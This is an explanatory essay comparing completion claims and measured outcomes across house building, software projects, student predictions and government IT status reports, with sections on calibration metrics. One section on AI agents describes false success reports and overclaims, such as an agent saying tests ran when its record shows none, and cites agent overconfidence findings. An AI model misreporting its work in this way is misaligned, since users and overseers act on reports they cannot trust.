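# Self-assessed progress and measured outcomes: how well people and AI agents judge when work is finished

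## What does it mean to judge that work is finished, and how is the judgement scored?

People who build things report how far along they are, predict when they will finish and eventually say that they have finished. A completion claim is a statement by the person or agent doing the work that all or part of it is finished. The measured outcome is the state of the work as established by something other than that person's or agent's word, such as a test, an acceptance decision or a clock. The two often differ, which matters because other people act on the claim, for example by paying an invoice or moving into a building.

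A builder who hands over the keys to a new house is claiming that it is finished. Knight and Guerrero (2025), in *New House Owners' Satisfaction Survey 2024*, asked 297 owners of new houses in New Zealand whether they had needed to call anyone back to repair defects after moving in, and 84% had. Of those, 67% had called back a plumber and 64% a painter. Yet 88% of the owners rated the overall quality of their house as good or very good, so most of the houses would count as unfinished if judged by call-backs but not if judged by owners' ratings. Only 8% of the owners invited to the survey completed it, so the true rate of call-backs could be noticeably higher or lower. In the United Kingdom, the Home Builders Federation's *New build homeowners report high levels of satisfaction* (2026) similarly found that most buyers reported some issue to their builder, usually something very minor such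 as a paint drip. The federation is a trade body with an interest in calling defects minor, but the paint drip shows why it is hard to judge whether a house is finished. Hardly anyone would call a house unfinished because of one, even though someone still has to come back and fix it.

### Four different statements

People on a building site might say, in the same week, "we're about 80% there", "you'll be in by March", "it's finished" and "the heating works". Listeners readily infer one of these statements from another, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

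"About 80% there" is an estimate of percent complete, the share of the total work already done. Nobody knows the total until the work ends. A programmer who is 80 hours into what she thinks is a 100-hour job will report 80%, but if the job takes 160 hours, she was actually 50% done. Evaluators can therefore score the estimate only in hindsight, and the score depends on whether they count hours, money or finished parts.

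A builder who says "You'll be in by March" is forecasting a date. The forecast combines a guess about how much work remains with a guess about the pace, which depends on weather, illness and the builder's other jobs. Its error is the number of days or weeks between the predicted move-in date and the actual one.

The completion claim proper, "It's finished", is true or false only relative to a list of conditions. If the parties wrote the list down beforehand, they have acceptance criteria, and checking the work against them is fairly mechanical. If they did not, or if the list has gaps, they are left to argue about whether the work is finished. In the New Zealand survey, 21% of owners thought their contract had left out something it should have included, with driveways, fences and letterboxes among the examples. If a contract omits the driveway, the builder may have met its terms while the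 owner still considers the job unfinished.

"The heating works" is a claim about behaviour. It can be true of a house whose garage has no roof, and false of a house where the builder has installed every item on the list but the boiler fails at the first frost.

### AI agents and work reports

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent asked to repair a login page might read the relevant files, change a few lines, run the tests, read the error message and change the lines again. A program called the harness passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and the tool outputs it received. At the end, the agent writes the user a work report, a message describing what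 it did and what state the work is in.

A reader can check a work report against the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run, and against the trajectory. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. If it holds none and the task has failed, the report is a false success. An agent that reports running the tests when its trajectory contains no such command has made an overclaim, even if the code is correct.

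### What the statements can be compared with

Tests are the usual measure for software. A test runs the work and compares its behaviour with what somebody specified in advance, which is quick, inexpensive and repeatable. But a test also reflects its author's assumptions. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents, which found a task that asked for a script without naming a file path, although its tests checked for the script at one particular path. An agent could do the job and still fail. In another case, the model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking exercise because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Tests can also pass work that is unfinished.

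As with all written rules, two engineers can read the same acceptance criteria and disagree about what they require in unusual cases. Anthropic advises writing a task so that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. This is hard to do, and the company treats a task that an agent never solves in many attempts as more likely broken than difficult.

An independent reviewer can notice things that a checklist leaves out. But expert human review is slow and expensive, and experts disagree, for instance about whether a literature survey is comprehensive. An LLM judge is a language model asked to assess another model's work or report. It costs less than a human expert but can give different verdicts on the same work, and somebody has to compare its verdicts with people's before relying on them.

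Even measuring elapsed time requires someone to decide which event marks the finish. If a house is handed over on the promised day with a plumber due back the following week, the work is on time if the handover counts as the finish, but late if the last repair does.

How work holds up in later use is the measure closest to what the recipient cares about, but it takes the longest to obtain. The Home Builders Federation bases its ratings of builders on surveys at eight weeks and nine months after buyers get their keys, so neither survey would capture a roof leak that starts in the third winter. By then it may also be hard to tell whether the builder's mistake or the owner's neglect caused the leak.

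### Scores for a stated probability

A claim that work is "done" can only be right or wrong. To measure how well a person or AI agent judges its work, researchers therefore often ask for the probability that a task will succeed or has succeeded. One estimate proves little, but researchers can score a hundred of them against the actual outcomes.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent attach a probability, from 0 to 100, to each action. It scores that number against the success of the whole run rather than the correctness of the action, since many routes lead to a working solution and several next steps may be equally good.

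Let $p_i$ be the probability that the builder states for task $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let there be $n$ tasks. The builder has perfect calibration if, among all the tasks given a probability $p$, a share $p$ succeeds:

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Confidence estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success do succeed. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this definition to compare an old five-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The modern network was more accurate but worse calibrated, so being good at a task does not guarantee being good at judging one's own performance on it. The modern network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy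 nearly matched.

The crudest measure of miscalibration is overconfidence, the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i.$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel in this difference. Suppose a builder is certain of success on half the tasks and certain of failure on the other half, and half of each group succeeds. The builder's overconfidence is zero, even though their certainty doesn't predict which tasks succeed.

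Expected calibration error, or ECE, is meant to catch such cases. One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between the success rate and the mean stated probability in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of tasks in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean stated probability}_m\bigr|.$$

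The choice of bins affects ECE. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can only lower the apparent error, because deviations in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. If bins are so narrow that they hold very few predictions, the gap between predicted and observed success in each bin is mostly chance, a problem also noted in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). With ten tasks in a bin and a true success rate of 35%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, so ECE reported to two decimal places in a small study deserves some suspicion.

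None of these measures covers discrimination, the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures, whatever the average level. The common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is no need to draw it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain the area as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. With $n_S$ successes and $n_F$ failures,

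$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_S\, n_F}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}} s(p_i, p_j),$$

where $s$ is 1 if $p_i > p_j$, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In their example a radiologist rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. That makes 2,958 possible pairs, and the radiologist's ratings put them in the right order 89% of the time, with ties counting half. Only the order enters the sum. Halving every stated probability would leave the AUROC where it was.

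The Brier score takes in both abilities at once. It is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasters, on a scale that ran to 2 because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. The algebra bears him out. If the real chance of success is $q$ and the builder states $p$, the expected penalty is

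$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The builder's choice of $p$ does not affect the last term, so the builder minimizes the expected penalty by stating the honest figure, $p = q$.

### A worked example

Suppose that a builder attempts 100 tasks and 35 succeed. Before each result is known, the builder estimates a 73% chance of success. The builder is overconfident by 38 percentage points, and the formula above gives a Brier score of $0.38^2 + 0.35 \times 0.65$, or about 0.37. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same average estimate and success rate when agents judged finished code on 100 programming tasks.

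Another builder, with the same results, says 35% every time. The calibration is perfect, and the Brier score falls to about 0.23, but the estimates don't help a recipient decide which tasks to recheck. Brier had noticed the same thing about rain. In his table of ten forecasts it rained three times, and a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have scored best by forecasting 30% every time.

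Two more builders make the contrast clearer. One gives fifty of the tasks a 60% chance of success, and 30 of them succeed. It gives the other fifty a 10% chance, and 5 succeed. The other builder sorts the tasks into the same two groups but gives figures 38 points higher, 98% and 48%.

| The builder says | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% every time | 38 points | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
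| 35% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 98% or 48% | 38 points | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

If the recipient has time to recheck fifty tasks and every estimate is the same, they can only pick at random and will find 32 or 33 of the 65 failures on average. If the builder said 60% or 10%, rechecking the low group finds 45. A builder who said 98% or 48% leads the recipient to the same fifty tasks and the same 45 failures, despite having a worse Brier score than a builder who says 35% every time. A recipient who knows the builder's record can also subtract 38 points from those estimates to calibrate them, but no correction can produce a ranking from identical estimates. Discrimination is therefore more useful than calibration for deciding what to recheck, while calibration is more useful for deciding whether to trust the whole batch.

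A builder who sincerely says "done" a hundred times has in effect stated 100% confidence each time. With 35 successes, the builder is overconfident by 65 percentage points and has a Brier score of 0.65, far worse than any in the table.

All of these figures assume that the count of 35 successes is correct. If the tests wrongly failed ten sound pieces of work, the real success rate was 45% and the builder who said 73% was overconfident by 28 points. If the tests wrongly passed ten faulty pieces, the real rate was 25% and the builder was overconfident by 48 points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats calibration against unreliable outcome labels as a separate statistical problem, but a study that checks its builders against a single set of tests has no second source of labels to correct for errors in the first.

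## Why do projects stay "90 percent complete" for so long?

A project with the 90% syndrome gets to about 90% complete on its original schedule, then stalls and finishes after about twice the planned time. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 1999) describes a computer-chip project, called Rattlesnake in the paper, that was planned to take 34 weeks. At week 34 it was reported to be 79% complete, and the remaining 21% took another 47 weeks.

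People who manage projects know the pattern well. O'Reilly's *Using Percentage Complete to Measure Progress*, an extract from a project management textbook, describes a progress line that climbs steadily to 80 or 90%, stays flat for a while and then suddenly reaches the end. Modern Analyst, a website for business analysts, has a joke about a programmer who was 90% done two weeks ago and now insists that he is really 90% done. SAP, which sells business software, lets companies cap the percentage that anyone can enter for an unfinished task. These examples don't establish how often the pattern occurs.

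### Abdel-Hamid's simulation of a NASA project

*Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) blames a combination of underestimating the job at the start and being unable to measure progress precisely, because unfinished software is hard to see. Abdel-Hamid reached this conclusion with a computer model that simulates a project step by step, recalculating staffing, output, errors and plans. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) describes the model and the real project behind it, DE-A, in which a team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wrote software to process a satellite's data and control which way the satellite pointed.

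| DE-A | Estimate at the start | Result | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program size (source instructions) | 16,000 | 24,400 | 53% |
| Effort (person-days) | 1,100 | 2,200 | 100% |
| Duration (working days) | 320 | 380 | 19% |

The problem begins when managers underestimate the work. DE-A's managers planned for two-thirds of the program's eventual size and half the labour it eventually took, and they used those figures to decide how many people to hire.

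For much of the project, the mistake would have been hard to see, because a half-built program doesn't show what is missing the way a house without a roof does. It is a set of files that may or may not work together. The names of the phases can also mislead. Zelkowitz (1988) found that programmers at Goddard were still designing some modules during the official coding phase, so a manager who marked design as complete when that phase began did so too early.

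Managers who can't see the work estimate progress by dividing the time spent so far by the time budgeted. Abdel-Hamid found this practice in his own field studies, especially in the early phases. When DE-A's team had spent 990 of the 1,100 person-days originally budgeted, this method would have put the project at 90%. The team eventually spent 2,200 person-days, so 990 was only 45% of the total. Reports made this way, which he calls "nothing more than an echo of the original plan", can't reveal an underestimate because they treat the original budget as the correct total.

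Near the end, the budget runs out, testing begins and people start counting what works. Managers discover the missing work all at once and must extend the schedule or hire. New staff are slower at first, and experienced staff lose time training them. DE-A's managers kept the original schedule through most of design and coding, although they could see the program growing. They hired heavily late in the project because NASA required the finished software 90 days before launch.

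In the model, underestimating the labour causes a worse stall than underestimating the program's size. Managers tend to notice fairly early that a program is growing, and can raise the budget to match. But they don't notice that each piece takes more work than expected until they have used most of the budget.

### A run with a growing task list

If a team counts tasks instead of dividing by the budget, the percentage it reports can stay the same for weeks. Suppose a team lists 100 tasks and finishes nine a week. After ten weeks it has finished 90 and reports 90%. Then the parts of the program have to work together for the first time, and for the next six weeks the team finds ten unlisted tasks a week, such as a converter for old files or a fix for a calculation that fails in leap years. It still finishes nine tasks a week, so at the end of those six weeks it has finished 144 of 160 tasks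 and again reports 90%.

| End of week | Tasks finished | Tasks on the list | Tasks left | Reported completion | Share of the final 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 56% |
| 12 | 108 | 120 | 12 | 90% | 68% |
| 14 | 126 | 140 | 14 | 90% | 79% |
| 16 | 144 | 160 | 16 | 90% | 90% |
| 18 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The team works at full speed for all six weeks and counts its tasks honestly in each report. Whenever someone asks how long the rest will take, the team answers "a week or two," which is correct for the tasks on the list that day.

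If $F$ is the number of tasks finished and $L$ the number listed, the reported figure is $F/L$, and it stays put as long as

$$\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta L} = \frac{F}{L}.$$

For a project to stay at exactly 90%, ten new tasks have to appear for every nine finished. If only five new tasks a week had appeared, the team would have finished in week 13. Keeping the percentage from rising at all therefore takes a lot of new work, probably more than most projects uncover at that stage.

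Rework can produce the same standstill without any new tasks. If the team finishes nine tasks a week and testers send back nine that it had already counted, a list of 100 tasks stays at 90%. Ford and Sterman built their own simulation around rework because Abdel-Hamid's explanation doesn't cover projects that stall even though their scope is clear and stable. In their model, checkers miss some of the flawed work. If 30 of 100 tasks need changes and the checkers catch 60% of those, 18 go back for repair, while the other 12 pass as finished and the next team builds on them. When a flaw surfaces later, both teams may have to redo work.

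Companies make this worse when they overlap phases to save time, because more people then build on work that may still change. Engineers also make it worse when they keep known errors to themselves. Rework on this scale is plausible, since Ford and Sterman cite an earlier finding that 40% of the code in large commercial programs needed rework.

### How far one simulated project can be trusted

In the simulation, two ordinary failings are enough to produce the 90 percent syndrome, even if nobody lies. The simulation also allows comparisons that no company would pay for, such as running the same project twice with different starting estimates.

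The model's match with DE-A is decent evidence for it, because Abdel-Hamid based the model on a field study of project managers at five organizations that did not include NASA. But the model has more than 100 causal links, so it could reproduce one project's history even if it has the causes wrong. Ford and Sterman's version, which emphasizes rework, produces a similar stall, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which cause was at work in a given project. A single project also can't show how common the syndrome is.

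DE-A is also unusual because its effort doubled but it finished only 60 working days late, far short of the doubled duration Ford and Sterman describe. Managers had a launch date to meet, so they added people to limit the delay. In a project without a launch date, the same mistake might have led to a long delay.

There is less observational evidence for this pattern than its familiarity would suggest. *Identifying the causes of poor progress in software projects* (Rainer and Hall, 2004) followed two year-long projects at IBM Hursley Park, a software laboratory in England, mainly through the minutes of status meetings. Project B finished in 57 weeks, as planned, while Project C took 59 weeks instead of the planned 48.

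Project C added 11 features to the 19 in its plan, and Project B made 12 unplanned design changes on top of its 13 planned features. Project B still finished on time, so added work doesn't always make a project late. Experienced project leaders expect the workload to grow, and some presumably schedule time for it.

In the minutes, 48% of the remarks about progress in Project B and 45% in Project C described slow progress or none. These shares probably exaggerate the trouble, since Project B's leader said he wanted to hear about poor progress and wasn't interested in good progress. Testers made 20 of Project B's 32 reports of poor progress, and defects were the most common cause, which fits the idea that problems surface late. But in Project C, designers and programmers made most of these reports.

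The minutes contain no running percentage, so we can't tell from them whether either project got stuck at 90%. They rarely include comparisons of actual progress with the plan. Project B's leader said that a work breakdown structure, the plan's list of tasks, is "only valid on the day it was created". If he was right, a percentage based on that list goes out of date just as fast.

Rainer (1999), in *An empirical investigation of software project schedule behaviour*, studied the same two projects using interviews and schedules as well as minutes. He could not pinpoint definite causes for a project finishing to plan or failing to. This is a reason to be cautious about any account, including Abdel-Hamid's, that attributes the delay to two factors.

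### Why people underestimate in the first place

Abdel-Hamid's explanation starts from an underestimate, and psychologists have studied why people make one. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies with university students.

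In the first study, researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when each would submit. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they had given. These averages understate the error because they exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

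These students were near the end of a long project, when the 90% syndrome sets in, and could see most of what they had written, but they still needed about 64% more time than they expected. Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor could have used the predictions to tell which theses would come in last, but they were too optimistic for scheduling examinations.

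In another study, 104 students each named one school task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They expected the school tasks to take 5.8 days and reported taking 10.7. For the other tasks, the figures were 5.0 and 9.2 days. The researchers told some students that they would check how accurate the predictions were. This made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing their school tasks on time, but only 37% did.

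Buehler and colleagues suspected that people predict by imagining the steps ahead and rarely consider how long similar work took them before. To test this, they had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday, made up 71% of the students' thoughts. Past experience made up 7%, and possible problems 3%.

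This fits the explanation, but in the same recordings, students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned past experience than students who finished late. The recordings can't show whether the explanation is correct, because so few students mentioned past experience that the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference.

A further experiment gives better evidence because the researchers changed what students thought about. When students were told to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, the average underestimate disappeared. In the last study, observers predicting other people's finishing times drew more on the past and overestimated how long the work would take. Together, these results make neglect of experience a good explanation for the bias, and they are why some remedies start from the record of similar projects.

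Removing the average bias doesn't necessarily make individual predictions more accurate. When Buehler and colleagues asked the thesis students when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could", the average prediction was 48.6 days, later than their best guesses and only about a week too early. But individual predictions were still typically off by 23 days, the same as for their best guesses.

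### Ranges that are too narrow

Someone unsure of a finish date can give a range, and if it is meant to cover 90% of outcomes, nine out of ten jobs should finish within it. People tend to make these ranges too narrow. The thesis study allows a rough check because each student gave a best-case date as well as a worst-case one. The best-case estimates averaged 27.4 days, about three weeks less than the worst-case estimates.

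| When the student finished | Students out of 37 |
|---|---|
| By the best-case date | 4 |
| Between the best-case and worst-case dates | 14 |
| After the worst-case date, or not at all during the study | 19 |

If these had been true 90% ranges, with the misses split evenly between early and late, about two students would have finished after their worst-case date, but nineteen did. The students never agreed to a figure of 90%, and some may have taken "as poorly as it possibly could" to mean a bad week rather than a broken leg. Even so, with half the group finishing later than their worst case, the estimates were too optimistic.

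Product developers would often need wide ranges. A manager at a company that Ford and Sterman worked with told them that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%. If the times followed a bell curve, 90% of them would fall between about 85% and 365% of the projection. For a product with a 12-month plan, an honest range would be 10 to 44 months. A client would probably prefer to hear "11 to 14 months", and a manager who gives the honest range risks sounding as if he doesn't know his job.

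### Objections to the evidence

Some of the published overruns come from selection. Suppose three firms bid on a job that will take any of them 100 days, and they estimate 80, 100 and 120. The estimates average 100, so the firms as a group have no bias, but the client picks the firm that said 80 and the job overruns by 25%. Writers also select when they choose famous failures as examples. Buehler and colleagues, for example, open with the Sydney Opera House, which planners expected to finish in 1963 for $7 million and which opened in 1973, scaled down, at $102 million.

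This objection is a good reason to distrust averages taken from approved bids or notorious projects. It also applies to the study of week-long tasks, because a student who expected an essay to take three weeks would not have named it as something to finish by next week. The study therefore drew on tasks that students were already optimistic about, which may explain part of the gap between 5.8 and 10.7 days. The thesis result is safer to rely on because nobody picked those students for their optimistic dates.

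Estimates can also turn into targets. Once a manager has promised a date, people hire, cut corners and work late to meet it, so the outcome is no longer an independent check on the forecast. Abdel-Hamid compares two estimating methods applied to DE-A. Both predict 237 days, but one predicts 3,500 person-days of effort and the other 1,305. A manager would need a team of about 15 under the first estimate and five or six under the second. Those teams would run the project differently, so it makes little sense to score both methods against the 2,200 person-days that DE-A took under a third plan.

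This objection is sound for projects with an official schedule, where an overrun reflects both the forecast and how people reacted to it. It applies less to the students' predictions, because the researcher who collected them had no power to enforce them. External deadlines did affect when the students worked. In the study of week-long tasks, the deadlines correlated strongly with actual finishing times (0.82) but only weakly with predicted ones (0.23). Much of the error in that study may have come from students not foreseeing that they would put the work off until it was nearly due, rather than from misjudging how many hours it would take.

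It is less clear whether people underestimate short tasks. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, reviews findings of underestimation across personal, academic and work tasks, but the size of the error varies widely. In the think-aloud study, where students stated their deadline before predicting, those who finished had expected to take 6.0 days and took 7.1, a far smaller error than the thesis students made. All of these tasks took days. People could easily overestimate chores that take a few minutes. For example, someone who guesses ten minutes for every small job will overestimate the two-minute ones.

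That would not keep a large project on schedule. In the run with the growing task list, the team judged its pace correctly and was late only because of the 60 tasks that nobody had listed. If it had overestimated every task a little and finished ten a week instead of nine, it would still have needed 16 weeks for a job it expected to finish in just over 11.

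## Do official status reports match what independent reviewers find?

A programmer may honestly underestimate the remaining work when she reports to her team leader. Her report then goes to the project manager and through several more people before it reaches whoever is paying for the project, and each person who passes it on can make it sound slightly better.

Suppose that a project planned to take a year is running 16 weeks late, and the programmers know it. The team leader expects the team to make up a quarter of the delay, so he reports 12 weeks. The project manager takes another quarter off for the same reason and reports nine weeks, and two more managers in turn do the same. The colours in the table follow the US government's scale for its computer projects: red for a schedule more than 30% off, yellow for 10 to 30% and green for less than 10%. *IT Dashboard* (2016) describes this scale.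 It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Who reports | Reported delay (weeks) | Share of the planned year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 30.8% | Red |
| Team leader | 12 | 23.1% | Yellow |
| Project manager | 9 | 17.3% | Yellow |
| Head of department | 6.8 | 13.0% | Yellow |
| Chief information officer | 5.1 | 9.7% | Green |

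If the true delay is $D$ and each of $k$ people reduces the figure they receive by a fraction $a$, the last one reports $D(1-a)^k$. This can happen without anyone lying. Any one of the four allowances might be reasonable, but together they count the same recovery four times. If some managers had increased the figure instead, the adjustments would have partly cancelled out.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

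Some people deliberately slant their reports. Researchers who study computer projects call the reluctance to report bad news about a troubled project the "mum effect". *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) found bias, generally optimistic, in more than 60% of the status reports it examined, according to *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*. If each report had an independent 60% chance of being biased, a status passed up through four reports would have less than a 3% chance of arriving unaltered. The reports probably aren't independent, since managers in the same company face similar pressures.

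The 60% figure includes small distortions as well as large ones, so it doesn't measure how inaccurate the reports were. It may also include reports that were too pessimistic. A manager who wants more staff has a reason to exaggerate a project's problems, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that project managers may inflate a risk score to get their superiors' attention.

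*Biased project status reports* surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies. They said they were more likely to bias their reports on large or important projects, and on projects with weak controls. If they were reasonably frank, bias is most common where a wrong report does the most harm. They may not have been frank, because their profession's code of ethics forbids biased reporting.

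MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* collects press reports on the 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance. A consulting firm gave a clear warning about the project in late March, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Yet some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and worked so badly for the first weeks that it put the whole health reform at risk.

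Those lawmakers accused the contractors and the administration of withholding information. They may be right, but the test schedule also left very little time to find out whether the parts of the project worked together. Some of the people who said it was on track may not have known how badly it was going.

### GAO's ratings of 95 federal projects

The US government publishes status ratings for its major computer projects on a website called the IT Dashboard. Each agency's chief information officer, the executive in charge of its computer systems, rates every project from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), and the website shows the rating as red, yellow or green. The ratings measure risk rather than completion, but Congress and the public use them to judge whether a project will deliver.

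GAO made its own ratings of 95 projects at 15 agencies. Each project was spending most of its budget on development. GAO used each project's risk register, the project team's list of what could go wrong, with a probability and an impact for each item. It combined the two into a risk level and gave 0 points for very low, 1 for low, 3 for moderate, 9 for high and 27 for very high. It then rated a project green if its average was below 3, yellow if it was at least 3 but below 9, and red if it was 9 or more.

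In GAO's example of the method, a register of ten risks averages 4.3 points, which is a yellow rating. One very high risk accounts for 27 of the 43 points. If the team had judged that risk to be high instead, the average would have been 2.5 and the project would have been rated green. GAO lowered some of the grades this method produced after looking at cost and schedule data, internal briefings and earlier audits.

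| Agency's rating | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) saw more risk than the agency did in 60 projects, the same level of risk in 22 and less in 13. The agencies rated 64% of the projects green, compared with 16% for GAO.

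GAO gave a red rating to 38% of the projects that agencies rated green, 41% of those they rated yellow and 33% of those they rated red. The agencies' colours were therefore no better than guessing at picking out the projects GAO rated red (AUROC 0.50, calculated from these counts). Uniform optimism alone wouldn't explain this, because the projects agencies rated red would still have been the ones that worried GAO most. Moving every project down a colour therefore wouldn't have corrected the ratings.

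### What the disagreement proves

Both GAO's colour ratings and the official ones are forecasts, and the comparison doesn't include how the 95 projects turned out, so it can't establish which were more accurate. Some of the disagreement also comes from the two sides measuring different things.

The Department of Defense considers all its major computer projects "inherently high risk" and rates them relative to one another, so a green rating means roughly that a project is no riskier than usual for the department. Six other agencies rated how well a team managed its risks rather than the risks themselves. For example, they checked that the risk register was up to date and that the team had a plan for each risk. A project could therefore rate well even if its register listed several serious problems that were likely to happen. GAO's ratings matched only 2 of the 14 ratings at these agencies.

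GAO compared its assessments with agencies' ratings for April 2015, but agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings that month. GAO agreed with 17 of the 55 updated ratings and only 5 of the 40 older ones. The older ratings included all 25 Defense projects, because the department updated its ratings twice a year. GAO says that using Defense's next update, in June, would have raised the number of matches for those projects from 4 to 10. Old ratings therefore explain part of the gap, but more than two-thirds of the updated ratings still differed from GAO's. Excluding Defense doesn't remove the gap either, since GAO saw more risk than the agencies did in 41 of the other 70 projects and less in 11.

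Reviewers often look at a project later than the people who reported on it, so they may blame those people for missing something nobody knew at the time. To avoid this, GAO used risk documents from March, which the April ratings should have taken into account, and ignored risks that teams added later.

GAO's method also has a weakness, because it relies on project teams to record their risks. The Department of Commerce rated one of its projects, the Integrated Dissemination Program, yellow and had considered red. Officials complained that the team wasn't open about its activities and had listed only generic risks. GAO rated the project green, partly because the risks in the register were low. The department's rating was probably more accurate, since it knew that the register was uninformative.

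Auditors also have an incentive to rate projects harshly. GAO would be embarrassed if it passed a project that later failed, but few people would criticise it for an unnecessary warning. Its adjustments for cost, schedule and earlier audits could only move ratings towards red.

An earlier GAO review, from 2013, found much more agreement. It judged 53 of 80 ratings consistent with the project's risk, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. The two reviews covered different sets of projects, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results came from the method. Given that difference, 60 out of 95 is not a reliable estimate of how often officials understate risk in general.

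The Environmental Protection Agency, which had one project in the sample, objected that a disagreement with GAO doesn't show that an agency ignores risk. GAO accepted this point but kept its recommendation because the agency might still be underreporting risk. The agency's objection is fair for a single project, but across 95 projects, honest differences of judgement should go in both directions. GAO rated the risk higher than the agencies did more than four times as often as it rated it lower. That is good evidence that GAO and the agencies used different standards, and moderate evidence that the agencies' standard was too lenient.

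GAO worked mostly from risk registers that the project teams had written, so its comparison is partly between two layers of the same organization, which strengthens the case against the agencies. At the Treasury, the team responsible for the Post Payment System had recorded 26 risks, 20 of which scored high overall and two of which pointed to a high probability of delay. The chief information officer rated the project green, and someone who looked only at the Dashboard would have seen none of the risks the team had recorded.

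Treasury officials answered that the project was well run and had previously kept its risks from becoming problems. The Social Security Administration said that the high risks in one of its projects were common to every project and didn't deserve such high scores. These are reasonable views for an experienced manager to hold, and they resemble the allowances in the example of the late project, where each manager trusts the team to recover.

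### The World Bank rates its projects twice

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has two groups rate completed projects by the same criteria. Bank staff rate the results in a completion report, and then the bank's Independent Evaluation Group rates the project again. According to the group's *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), its reviewers work from the staff's report and an interview with the last leader of the project team. They review every completed project and finished 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year.

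Project outcomes get one of six ratings, from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. According to the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG)'s *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024), the average rating rose from 3.8 in 2013 to 4.3 in 2020 and stayed there through 2023. IEG rated about 84% of projects moderately satisfactory or better, though it had not yet reviewed some of the most recently closed ones.

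These averages include only the evaluators' ratings, so they don't show how optimistic the staff were. The staff's ratings could have averaged 4.4 or 5 when the evaluators' averaged 4.3. Measuring the difference requires both ratings for each project. It would also help to count how many ratings the evaluators lowered and how many they raised, since the changes can cancel out in an average.

Even a large difference between official reports and reviewers' findings would need careful interpretation, because reviewers may mark a project down when poor data leaves staff unable to prove that it succeeded, even if the reviewers haven't found that it failed. The Independent Evaluation Group found inadequate monitoring and evaluation in more than a third of the World Bank operations it rated.

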